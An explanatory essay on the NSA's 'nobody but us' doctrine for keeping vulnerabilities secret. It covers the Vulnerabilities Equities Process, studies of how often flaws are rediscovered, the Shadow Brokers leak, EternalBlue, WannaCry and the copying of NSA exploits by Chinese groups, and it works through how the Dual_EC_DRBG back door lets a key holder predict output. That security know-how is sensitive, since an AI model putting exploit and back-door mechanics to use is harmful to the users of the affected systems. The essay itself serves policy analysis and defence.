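# NOBUS ("Nobody But Us"): the NSA's test for keeping a capability secret, and the analogy with frontier AI

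## What "nobody but us" means and the argument behind it

NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", is a term used by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones. It describes a weakness in a computer system, or a means of spying, that the NSA judges only the United States can find or use. NSA staff treat such a weakness as safe to keep secret and exploit because they expect no enemy to turn it against Americans. The belief that one country or company can keep the abilities of the most advanced AI models to itself rests on similar reasoning.

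A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or encryption that lets someone do what the system should prevent, such as reading another person's files. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. Once the product's maker (the vendor) learns of the flaw, it can write a patch, a correction that users install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about, so no patch exists, and even an owner who installs every update will struggle to keep out an attacker who can exploit it.

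When the NSA finds or buys a zero-day, it can tell the vendor or stay silent and write an exploit. If it tells the vendor, the patch protects everyone who installs it, including foreign targets, but staying silent leaves all the product's users exposed, including Americans.

This conflict is fairly new. *Nobody But Us*, Ben Buchanan's 2017 essay for the Hoover Institution, illustrates the older situation with two cipher machines from the Second World War. German forces enciphered their messages on Enigma, and American forces used SIGABA. Both were rotor machines, but they were separate devices, and each side guarded its own. American troops had orders to destroy a SIGABA before the enemy could capture it. The Allies captured an Enigma, which helped them read German messages without weakening SIGABA.

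Governments now run the same operating systems as their rivals, and terrorists carry the same phones as everyone else. If the NSA keeps a Windows vulnerability secret because a foreign army uses Windows, much of the US government stays vulnerable too. Buchanan also gives the example of the Signal protocol, which a criminal group may use to encrypt its messages but which also encrypts those of a billion WhatsApp users.

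### Hayden's test

In October 2013, Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA from 1999 to 2005, described how the agency decides whether to leave a flaw unfixed. He said that exploiting some flaws takes large resources, even for someone who knows all about them. For example, a flaw might weaken an encryption method but still require "four acres of Cray" supercomputers in the basement to exploit. The agency then has to judge who else could do this. If nobody else could, Hayden held, the agency is not "ethically or legally compelled" to get the flaw fixed and may exploit it to keep Americans safe.

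Hayden's criterion applies to single vulnerabilities, but Buchanan describes a whole approach to signals intelligence (spying on communications and data). In his account, the United States tries to block every kind of interception that other countries could manage, and leaves open only the kinds so difficult or so hard to reach that it alone can use them. NSA staff sometimes call this approach NOBUS, and often follow it without naming it. Rivals may know that a NOBUS capability exists, as long as they cannot match it. Buchanan thinks the approach worked well while many adversaries had adopted digital communication but not learned to secure it, and that it has since come under serious strain.

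### Four sources of exclusivity

Buchanan groups the capabilities by type of operation. They can also be grouped by what stops other countries from having them, which gives four categories: computing power, secret knowledge, privileged access and a secret key.

The clearest case of computing power involves the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret number over a line that anyone can tap. They first agree openly on a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. One computer picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g*^*a* after division by *p*. The other picks a secret *b* and sends the remainder of *g*^*b*. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder. Both get the remainder of *g*^(*ab*), which is their key. An eavesdropper sees *p*, *g* and the two remainders but needs *a* or *b* to compute the key,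 and recovering either by the standard methods takes an enormous amount of computing when the prime is large.

But most of that computing depends only on *p*. An attacker who does it once for a given prime then needs little extra computing to break each connection that uses that prime. Many of the world's systems share the same few primes, so one very large computation lets an attacker break a great many connections.

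Buchanan reports an estimate that a supercomputer able to crack one such prime a year would cost several hundred million dollars to build. Cracking a single prime would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted tunnels that organizations use to link offices and remote staff. Cracking another would open around one-fifth of the encryption that commonly protects web traffic. The NSA could afford this, since its budget exceeds $10 billion, with more than $250 million a year for BULLRUN, its program for breaking encryption. Nobody outside the agency knows for certain that it did this, but the researchers Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger concluded that it fits the known facts about the NSA's large-scale decryption better than any other explanation.

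Publishing the idea did not give anyone else the machine, which is why the case fits Hayden's criterion well. But the only barrier is cost, and other large states could find several hundred million dollars. As Buchanan concedes, outsiders cannot see how much supercomputing power foreign intelligence agencies have.

Rivals are kept from exploiting an ordinary software flaw only by not knowing about it. The NSA looks for zero-days itself, buys them from sellers, and has intercepted the crash reports that Windows computers send over the internet, hoping they would point to exploitable bugs. Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear program, used at least five zero-days. EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA reportedly kept for five years, also relied on a flaw of this kind.

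Privileged access comes from geography and law. According to a leaked NSA estimate, about 90 percent of the world's internet traffic at one time crossed the United States, partly because old pricing rules made that route cheaper even when it was longer. Most traffic between South American countries went through Miami. American companies also hold much of the world's data and must answer American legal demands. One program of such demands, PRISM, supplied material for one in seven of the NSA's intelligence reports. Buchanan judges that Russia and China almost certainly cannot compel American firms to hand over as much, and their own firms hold far less.

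A back door is a weakness deliberately built into a system and protected by a secret key, so that only those who have the key can use it. The usual example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator whose specification the NSA edited. Anyone who had the key could read data whose encryption relied on the generator, but the encryption looked sound to everyone else.

### "Nobody else can use it" and "nobody else will find it"

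Calling a flaw NOBUS can mean either that nobody else can use it, even with full knowledge of it, or that nobody else will find it. Hayden's example and privileged access both support the first claim. Most software flaws don't, because a competent programmer who learns of one can usually write an exploit without acres of computers. Calling such a flaw NOBUS is therefore a prediction that nobody else will find it. *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, an August 2016 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes the agency's practice in these terms. The NSA tries to work out whether it alone can find the problem, and may keep quiet if it believes so. Schneier considers that evaluation prone to "hubris and optimism".

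The difference matters most when the secret gets out. If a newspaper prints every detail of an American cable tap, foreign targets may encrypt or reroute their traffic. According to NSA files that Buchanan cites, an adversary who merely learns what the agency can break is able to avoid it. The United States then loses intelligence, but its own communications are about as safe as before, because the leak doesn't give any other country a cable to tap. If the newspaper prints the details of a software flaw instead, the United States loses intelligence and every unpatched American computer running that software is open to attack.

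A secret key falls between these cases. Knowing that a back door exists does not give anyone the key, but a thief who steals the key gets the same access the NSA had.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Since 2010 the US government has used an internal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it secret. "Equities" here means the interests different agencies have at stake. The journalist Kim Zetter describes the steps in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. An agency that discovers a zero-day describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, including the CIA, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Those agencies have five days to say how either choice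 would affect their work. If they cannot agree, a review board votes.

The agency has seven business days to disclose a flaw after the board votes to do so. If the board votes to withhold it, the board reviews the flaw every year. If the government learns in the meantime that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting it, the members have one business day to reconsider.

Some flaws are exempt from this review, including those an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement. Zetter explains that a seller insists on such an agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers some of the flaws least likely to qualify as "nobody but us".

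For the first few years the procedure existed mainly on paper. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA reviewed the flaws it found without bringing them to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The public learned of the VEP only in April 2014, after researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use for encryption. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years. The government denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that it had a procedure biased toward disclosing flaws.

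In a White House statement that month, Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, listed nine things to ask when an agency wants to withhold a flaw:

- how far core internet infrastructure, other critical systems, the US economy and national security systems depend on the vulnerable product
- whether the flaw poses a significant risk if it stays unpatched
- how much harm an adversary nation or criminal group could do with it
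- how likely the government is to know if someone else exploits it
- how badly the government needs the intelligence
- whether it could get the intelligence another way
- whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it
- how likely someone else is to discover it
- whether anyone can patch the flaw or reduce its effects

The NOBUS judgment is thus one of several considerations. Daniel's list includes no question about whether someone might steal the secret from the government or leak it.

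A revised 2017 charter put the National Security Council in charge of the process. The charter gives priority to the public's interest and the security of critical systems, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using a flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Congress has since passed a law that requires reporting on the process. The rest is policy, as Zetter points out, and a sitting administration can change it.

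It is hard to tell how often the government discloses vulnerabilities. The best-known figure comes from the NSA's public infographic *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015). The agency said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the vulnerabilities found in products that had gone through its internal review and were made or used in the United States. The remaining 9 percent included flaws that vendors had fixed before the NSA notified them and flaws it withheld for national security reasons. But current and former officials said in The Japan Times (2015) that the agency often used a flaw for its own attacks before telling the vendor.

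Schneier objects that the undisclosed 9 percent could be one vulnerability or a thousand, and that the NSA never explained what it counts as a vulnerability. Many flaws are of no use to an attacker, so the agency can disclose them and raise its disclosure rate without giving up any capability. An agency that found 1,000 flaws, could exploit only 90, and kept all 90 could truthfully report a disclosure rate of 91 percent. The percentage alone therefore cannot settle whether the NSA favors defense, though the objection does not prove that the agency did anything like this.

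The government released absolute numbers a decade later, but they did not help much. According to the one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the VEP in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. ODNI could not say how many of them vendors had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. Zetter found that, by early 2025, this was the only such appendix ODNI had made available, though the law called for others going back to 2018. The appendix does not count the flaws the government kept, so nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from it. The ten reconsidered flaws do show that some secrets are temporary. If the board released them because other parties had begun to exploit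 them, they would also help show how often others find the government's zero-days, but ODNI gave no reasons for the releases.

Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University and former US cybersecurity official, told Zetter that the Trump administration could reverse the default, so that agencies keep a flaw unless they have a reason to disclose it. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argues that the process must change because AI is driving a coming flood of vulnerabilities. The government has meanwhile promoted Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought its promises were overblown but said it could help organizations decide what to patch first.

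### The argument in four premises

Anyone who keeps a capability secret on NOBUS grounds relies on four premises:

1. No one else has the capability or will soon find it.
2. Keeping and using the capability will not hand it to others, whether through theft, a leak or a target who notices the attack and copies the method.
3. If exclusivity ends, the holder will notice in time to limit the harm, for instance by warning the vendor so that users can patch.
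4. The gain from keeping the capability outweighs the expected harm.

The expected harm in premise 4 is roughly the chance that another party gets the capability, multiplied by the damage that party could do before the holder notices and users protect themselves. Premises 1 and 2 concern the chance, and premise 3 concerns the damage. If all four premises hold, the holder is better off keeping the capability than disclosing it.

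## Will someone else find it? Schneier's critique and the data on rediscovery

For an ordinary software flaw, premise 1 holds only if no rival finds the same flaw independently. Security researchers call this rediscovery or collision. Between 2014 and 2016, Bruce Schneier stopped believing that the NSA could predict when it would happen.

In May 2014, Schneier wrote in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that holding back only the flaws nobody else could find "seems to be the appropriate general framework", but added that many security experts did not know how to make NOBUS decisions. In *Simultaneous Discovery of Vulnerabilities* (2016), he concluded that NOBUS "is not a useful concept". He made the charge of "hubris and optimism" that August. His advice that the government should fix almost all the flaws it finds hardly changed over this period, but his opinion of NOBUS as the test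 for choosing the exceptions did.

### Sparse or plentiful flaws

In a 2014 essay, Schneier argued that the choice between patching a flaw and keeping it secret depends on how many flaws software contains. If flaws are sparse, each patch removes a sizable share of what attackers could use, and may stop a rival who already knows the flaw from using it. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so patching the American finds barely slows the Chinese. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, which favors secrecy.

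Suppose a program has *N* flaws and two teams each find *k* of them at random. On average, they have *k*²/*N* flaws in common. If each team finds 100 flaws, they share about 20 when the program has 500 flaws, but only about one when it has 10,000.

Schneier replies that searchers don't find flaws at random, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. When one person finds a flaw, somebody else has probably just found it too or soon will. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 flaws are easy and both teams find only easy ones. Of the 100 flaws each team finds, about 50 are now the same, even though the total number of flaws hasn't changed.

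He gives two examples. Heartbleed went unnoticed for about two years, and then Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other. A flaw in glibc, a code library that many Linux programs use, went unnoticed for seven years before at least two groups found it at around the same time.

These cases show that near-simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often, because flaws that only one person found don't make memorable stories. Both flaws also lasted for years, so someone who found either one early and assumed nobody else would find it would have been right for most of that time. And "not a useful concept" goes too far for capabilities that depend on computing power or a secret key, since finding the same flaw doesn't provide either.

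### Counting duplicate bug reports

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris tried to measure the rate of rediscovery. They collected reports of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained Heartbleed. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it.

Their original version, from July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), 15 to 20 percent of them were found independently at least twice within a year. The abstract also suggested that rediscovery of the government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

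Dave Aitel, a security researcher, checked the data the next day and reported on the blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) that most of the Chrome duplicates were false. Google tests Chrome with fuzzers, programs that feed software junk data until it crashes. The fuzzers file bug reports automatically, and they had often filed several for the same flaw. The team had counted 468 duplicates among 3,397 Chrome flaws. Aitel thought only about 45 were real, or 1.3 percent of the flaws, because only those had an official vulnerability number.

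Herr and Schneier admitted the mistake within days, in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017). They also withdrew the claim about a third of zero-days, because outsiders don't know what kinds of flaws intelligence agencies hold. The team then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and published a revision in October. Of the 2,679 flaws it covered, 340, or 12.7 percent, had more than one discoverer. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox, 21.9 percent for Android and 3.5 percent for OpenSSL.

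Aitel's filter was probably too strict. One Chrome flaw in the revised data has no official number, yet two unconnected people reported it ten days apart in December 2010. Before the revision came out, Aitel had also made a broader objection on CyberSecPolitics (2017). Most of the Android collisions he examined involved flaws in one media library, and he attributed those collisions to fuzzers too. He wrote that a rate of about 5 percent a year matched researchers' experience and 20 percent did not. In a later CyberSecPolitics post (2017), he doubted that any single percentage could describe the problem.

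Herr and colleagues answer that a rediscovery still counts when both people used the same fuzzer, and that attackers can run fuzzers too. This is a good answer for any flaw a fuzzer can find. But if the NSA mostly keeps flaws that take an expert months of reading code to find, its collision rate should be lower.

The count has other weaknesses. Some make rediscovery look rarer than it is, and others make it look more common. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so the count stops then, which for open-source projects can be within a week. The data omit Heartbleed's double discovery because OpenSSL's records credit only one finder. But some bounty hunters report the same flaw under several names to collect more money. The sample also contains only reported flaws, so it probably leaves out many of the obscure ones that an intelligence agency would most want to keep.

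### A private stock of exploits

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied flaws closer to the kind an agency keeps. The RAND Corporation, the research institute where they worked, obtained data on 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group they call BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart believed these exploits resembled what a sophisticated state might have.

They looked up what had happened to the flaw behind each exploit. Outsiders had found and published 75, and BUSBY had disclosed 8 itself. Programmers had removed 21 while revising their code, without recognizing them as security flaws. The public still did not know of 79, and the status of the other 24 was uncertain.

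Ablon and Bogart then calculated what share of such a stock outsiders find in a given period if its owner regularly discards flaws that have become public. The median was 5.76 percent for one-year periods and 0.87 percent for 90-day periods. Over the full 14 years, if the owner discarded nothing, the share was about 40 percent. They estimated that a flaw stays secret for an average of 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter become public within about 18 months, and another quarter stay secret for more than nine and a half years.

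Long average lives help the case for secrecy, but a NOBUS judgment also requires picking out the flaws that will last. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant link between how long a flaw survived and its type, the platform, the type of exploit or the openness of the source code. Their sample was small, so they may have missed a real effect. Still, their result is better evidence for Schneier's doubts about the NSA's evaluation than his anecdotes are.

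The data also suggest that bought flaws tend not to stay secret for long. BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and seven of them had become public, after less than a year and a half on average. The sample is tiny, but the result adds to the doubts about exempting some bought flaws from the VEP.

RAND's study drew criticism too. In a 2017 post, now on Flashpoint's website, the security company Risk Based Security wrote that 5.7 percent looked far too low and complained that nobody could check the figure because the data were secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND measured how often secret flaws become public, while critics of secrecy worry most about adversaries who find the flaws and stay silent. Herr's team did not count those undisclosed discoveries either.

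The studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Herr's team measured overlap among people who report bugs, many of whom use similar tools on the same popular products, while Ablon and Bogart measured overlap between one private group and everyone who publishes. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private teams may look for different flaws and use different methods, which would make overlap rare.

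### What a yearly rate implies

If outsiders have a constant chance *r* of finding a flaw each year, the chance that it stays unfound for *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table applies this formula to the published rates.

| Yearly rate | Source | Chance of staying unfound for five years | Expected finds per year in a stock of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 75% | about 3 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 51% | about 6 |
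| 15% | Herr and colleagues, original low figure | 44% | 7 or 8 |
| 20% | Herr and colleagues, original high figure | 33% | 10 |

If each flaw has a 5.7 percent chance of being rediscovered in a year, an agency with 50 flaws has only a 5 percent chance (0.943^50) of getting through the year without outsiders finding at least one, even though keeping any single flaw looks fairly safe. Researchers at Columbia University had estimated the NSA's stock at 50 to 250 flaws.

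This calculation assumes that every flaw has the same chance of discovery, that the chance stays the same each year, and that finding one flaw doesn't affect the others. The last assumption is clearly wrong. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when someone publishes a flaw, many others search the same part of the code. Discoveries therefore come in clusters, so an agency would have more years with no losses, and more years with several, than the formula predicts.

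The rediscovery rate may also fall as flaws age, because searchers find the easy ones early and leave the hard ones. Errata Security's *Some non-lessons from WannaCry* (2017) uses this argument to defend secrecy, claiming that a flaw not rediscovered in its first year probably never will be. Ablon and Bogart's data give this argument little support, since a constant rate fitted their survival curve reasonably well.

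However, a constant rate of 5.7 percent a year does not fit that curve. At that rate, only a quarter of flaws would become public within five years, while Ablon and Bogart estimated that about half do. Their average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly rate of about 13.5 percent, close to the revised figure from Herr's team.

The two numbers differ because they come from different calculations. The lifespan estimate uses 127 flaws that were either still secret or already public. The 5.7 percent is a median over one-year periods, for a stock that also includes flaws of uncertain status and flaws that programmers removed by accident. Leaving out those additional flaws may make lifespans look too short, while including them makes the yearly rate look low. Defenders of secrecy usually quote the 5.7 percent, but an official planning to keep a flaw for years should give the lifespan figures at least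 as much weight.

These rediscovery rates don't measure the chance of an attack. When a bug hunter reports a flaw, the agency loses a capability but users get a patch. The danger comes from a rival who finds the flaw and keeps it secret.

### The leaked NSA tools

The best evidence about the software flaws the NSA kept secret comes from the Shadow Brokers, a group that published stolen NSA tools in 2016 and 2017. The files it released in August 2016, probably stolen in 2013, contained attacks on firewalls, the devices that screen a network's traffic. Schneier noted that others had found many of the flaws in the meantime, and called them "run-of-the-mill vulnerabilities" that amateur hackers could discover.

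The Windows tools released in April 2017, by contrast, are evidence that a flaw can go undiscovered by others for years. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow Brokers*, counted eight flaws. Microsoft had already patched three by the presumed date of the theft, 2012 or 2013. Of the other five, one was found in real attacks and patched in 2014. Microsoft patched the remaining four only after the NSA told it about them in early 2017. Schneier, though a critic of the NSA's secrecy, concluded that nobody had independently discovered those four.

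One of them was the flaw behind EternalBlue. Errata Security counts it as a success for the NOBUS judgment, because the NSA used it for at least five years before the leak and nobody else found it. But a reader of Schneier's post objected that the evidence shows only that nobody announced these flaws. A Russian or Chinese agency that found one would have had the same reasons as the NSA to keep quiet.

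Five flaws are also too few to settle which rate is right. Suppose each was open to discovery for about four years. The chance that outsiders would find at most one of the five is then about 72 percent at a rate of 5.7 percent a year, about 30 percent at 12.7 percent, and about 9 percent at 20 percent. The Windows record is therefore weak evidence against the highest estimate and little evidence for or against the others. Herr and colleagues add that nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock leaked.

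### What AI does to the rates

These measurements all predate AI systems that can find flaws the way an expert does. Ablon and Bogart reported estimates of only 300 to 3,000 top-tier vulnerability researchers in the world. If collisions were rare because there were few experts and private teams used unusual methods, a widely available AI system that can do expert work should make collisions more common.

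AI systems have already found many software flaws. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had given only to selected organizations, found 271 flaws in Firefox. For comparison, Herr's team listed 1,119 Firefox flaws of all severities for 2012 to 2016, or about 224 a year. AI has also found bugs that had survived in software for decades.

The old bugs matter for premise 1 because a flaw's long survival used to be a reason to expect it to stay secret. But survival shows only that the flaw was hard to find for those searching at the time. Suppose a flaw has stayed secret for ten years with a 5.7 percent chance of rediscovery each year, and AI then raises that yearly chance to 30 percent (a number chosen only for illustration). The flaw's chance of staying secret for another five years drops from 75 percent to 17 percent.

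Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean more collisions, because if flaws are plentiful enough, two AI searches could each find hundreds and have few in common. The 271 Firefox flaws don't show how much two searches would overlap, since one system found them all. Researchers could measure the overlap by running separate systems on the same code and comparing the results. Experience with fuzzers suggests that it might be large. Aitel observed that fuzzers "naturally collide a lot", and many people running the same few AI models might also find the same flaws.

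If software makers are the first to search with AI, it will shrink the NSA's stock of secret vulnerabilities and protect users. If a foreign agency is first, users stay exposed and the NSA may not know that it has lost its exclusivity. The paper Schneier shared in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* describes AI-enabled discovery emerging in both the United States and China, so the NSA can't count on software makers searching first.

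## Can the secret be kept? The Shadow Brokers, EternalBlue and Juniper

A rival that never finds a flaw on its own can still get it by stealing the NSA's exploit, or by copying the exploit after the NSA uses it in an attack. If the capability is a back door, an intruder may be able to replace the secret key with its own. All three have happened to tools or systems that researchers link to the NSA. These cases count against premise 2, that keeping and using a capability will not give it to others. How much they matter depends on whether the NSA noticed in time to limit the harm (premise 3) and whether the intelligence was worth it (premise 4).

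### Theft: EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Server Message Block, which Windows computers use to share files over a network. An attacker could run programs on a vulnerable computer by sending it specially crafted data. After breaking into one machine in an organization, the attacker could quickly take over the others.

The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years. Emptywheel's 2017 blog post *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite”* quotes former employees who spoke to The Washington Post. One called the intelligence haul "unreal", and another said using the exploit was "like fishing with dynamite". They also knew the danger, and one said that if a target discovered the exploit and turned it on the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable". Discovery was a real possibility because EternalBlue often crashed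 the computers it attacked in its early days. According to SC Magazine, some NSA staff wanted to tell Microsoft.

*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a report for the security company Check Point, gives most of the dates of the events that followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 13, 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first NSA tools and announce an auction of others |
| January 8, 2017 | The group posts a file listing that shows it has EternalBlue and related exploits |
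| February 14, 2017 | Microsoft cancels its monthly security update and moves the fixes to March |
| March 14, 2017 | Microsoft patches the flaw |
| April 14, 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| May 12, 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins |
| June 27, 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins |

The NSA warned Microsoft at some point before the March patch, after learning of the theft, but the exact date is not public.

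WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. SC Magazine reported more than 300,000 infected computers, and Reuters' *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reported infections in at least 150 countries. The attack also forced shutdowns throughout Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya, which hit Ukraine and then spread abroad, used EternalBlue as one way to move between computers. Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the cost of each attack in the billions.

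Microsoft's patch had been out for 59 days when WannaCry began and for 105 days when NotPetya did. Premise 3 held in the sense that the NSA noticed the theft and Microsoft fixed the flaw a month before the exploit became public. Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* (2017), credits the warning with preventing "a true disaster". The Department of Homeland Security also ran what an official called an "aggressive awareness campaign" to get companies to install the patch.

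But a patch protects only the people who install it. Even after WannaCry made headlines worldwide, enough computers stayed unpatched for NotPetya to spread six weeks later. Owners of Windows XP and other old versions, which Microsoft no longer supported, had no free patch until the day after WannaCry began. At least one other leaked exploit, code-named EpMo, used a flaw that Microsoft didn't fix until May 9, 25 days after the leak. So "in time" must mean early enough for users to protect themselves, which can take months longer than writing the patch.

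The other delay came before the warning. The Shadow Brokers claimed that the Windows exploits came from a 2013 disk. If so, a thief may have had EternalBlue for more than three years before the patch. Emptywheel points out that the US military had not yet updated its most vulnerable software in 2013. The thief might therefore have been able to use the exploit against the military, but nobody outside the government knows whether anyone tried.

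The firewall tools that the group released in August 2016 are a clearer case of a late warning. In Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016), four people with direct knowledge of the investigation said that an NSA employee or contractor had left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier and admitted the mistake soon afterward. The NSA didn't warn the firewall makers. It adjusted its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools, and when it saw no foreign spies or criminals using them on American or allied targets, it felt no obligation to give a warning.

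This made some sense. If a rival had used the tools, the NSA could have learned whom the rival was attacking, and in the meantime it could keep using them itself. But the sensors could detect the tools only when someone used them, and a thief may not use a stolen tool, or may use it where the NSA isn't looking. The episode also shows that noticing a loss doesn't guarantee a warning, because the agency has a reason to wait if a warning would end whatever value the capability has left.

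### Capture: copying an exploit from an attack

To use an exploit, an attacker has to send it to somebody else's computer. If the target records its network traffic or finds the files afterward, it may be able to work out what the attacker did and build its own version. Buchanan warned in a 2017 essay that strong adversaries can discover capabilities once the United States deploys them. Two later investigations found good evidence that this had happened.

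Both concern the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a team of hackers that researchers widely believe is part of the NSA. *Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the security company Symantec, found that another group was using Equation Group tools at least a year before the April 2017 leak. Symantec calls this group Buckeye and doesn't name its country, but Axios describes it as linked to China. On March 31, 2016, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group program that loads more malicious code onto a computer. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

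Buckeye got in by combining two Windows flaws, both unknown to Microsoft at the time. Two of the leaked Equation Group exploits, though not EternalBlue, relied on one of these flaws, and Microsoft patched it in the same March 2017 update. The other flaw was Buckeye's own addition to the attack, and Microsoft patched it in March 2019, after Symantec reported it.

How Buckeye got the tools is unknown. Symantec thinks the group most likely rebuilt them from network traffic it had captured, possibly during an Equation Group attack. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar differed from the leaked one and supported newer releases of Windows. Buckeye also never used the Equation Group's software for managing the tools, which suggests that it got only a few pieces. Symantec thinks it less likely that Buckeye broke into a badly secured server or had help from an insider.

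Buckeye's known targets were in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. Symantec saw no attacks with these tools inside the United States, so the known harm to Americans was small. But the case counts against premise 3. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News that the group had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing". The NSA may have noticed and said nothing, but Microsoft patched the shared flaw only when the Shadow Brokers were about to publish.

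The finding also complicates Schneier's conclusion that nobody independently discovered four of the flaws used by the leaked Windows tools. He may still be right, since copying an exploit doesn't count as independently discovering the flaw, but someone else was already using one of the flaws that Microsoft patched that March.

Itkin and Cohen's case did involve a likely American target. In early 2017, the computer incident team at the US defense contractor Lockheed Martin caught an unknown Windows exploit and reported it to Microsoft. The exploit gave an attacker who was already on a computer full control of it. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to a Chinese group, APT31. Four years later, Itkin and Cohen showed that the exploit was a copy of EpMe, an Equation Group exploit dating from 2013 or earlier. APT31 had built the core of its copy by October 2014.

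Several details in the code are evidence of copying. Both versions contain the same arbitrary constants, including a pair of characters that makes no sense as a phrase in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. APT31's version also has code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group had a reason to include that code, because EpMe shared parts with EpMo, which did work on Windows 2000. APT31 apparently left it in without understanding its purpose.

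APT31 had copied details from both the 32-bit and the 64-bit versions of EpMe, so Itkin and Cohen concluded that it had the actual files. It could have captured them when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target or some other network that APT31 was watching. It could also have stolen them by breaking into the Equation Group's own systems.

For four years the public record showed only that a Chinese group had a Windows zero-day. Anyone counting rediscoveries would have assumed the group found it independently. Some apparent rediscoveries of government exploits may be copies. If so, the NSA has more control over its losses than the rediscovery rates suggest, because it decides how often to use each exploit, and each use gives others a chance to copy it.

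Suppose, for illustration, that each operation carries a 1 percent chance that the target captures the exploit. The chance that the exploit is still exclusive is about 90 percent after ten operations and about 37 percent (0.99^100) after 100. Buchanan concludes that the United States should save its NOBUS capabilities for when it needs them most. Saving them lowers the risk of capture but also reduces the intelligence they collect.

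### Takeover: the Juniper back door

A back door with a secret key should be harder to lose, because neither a target who watches it in use nor someone who studies the product can work out the key. This was true of Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator whose specification the NSA edited.

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can usually break the encryption. Dual_EC_DRBG produces its numbers with an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of the point. Computers can do this quickly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the number from the starting point and the result.

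The generator uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, and keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it does two things:

1. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the x-coordinate of the result.
2. It multiplies *P* by *s* and takes the x-coordinate of that result as its next secret number.

Suppose an eavesdropper knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. In Juniper's version, one output contains 30 of the 32 bytes of the x-coordinate of *sQ*, so the eavesdropper tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing two. Multiplying the correct point by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*. The x-coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number, which lets the eavesdropper predict everything that follows. Whoever chooses *Q* can arrange to know *d*, and nobody else can tell by looking at *Q* whether they did. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007.

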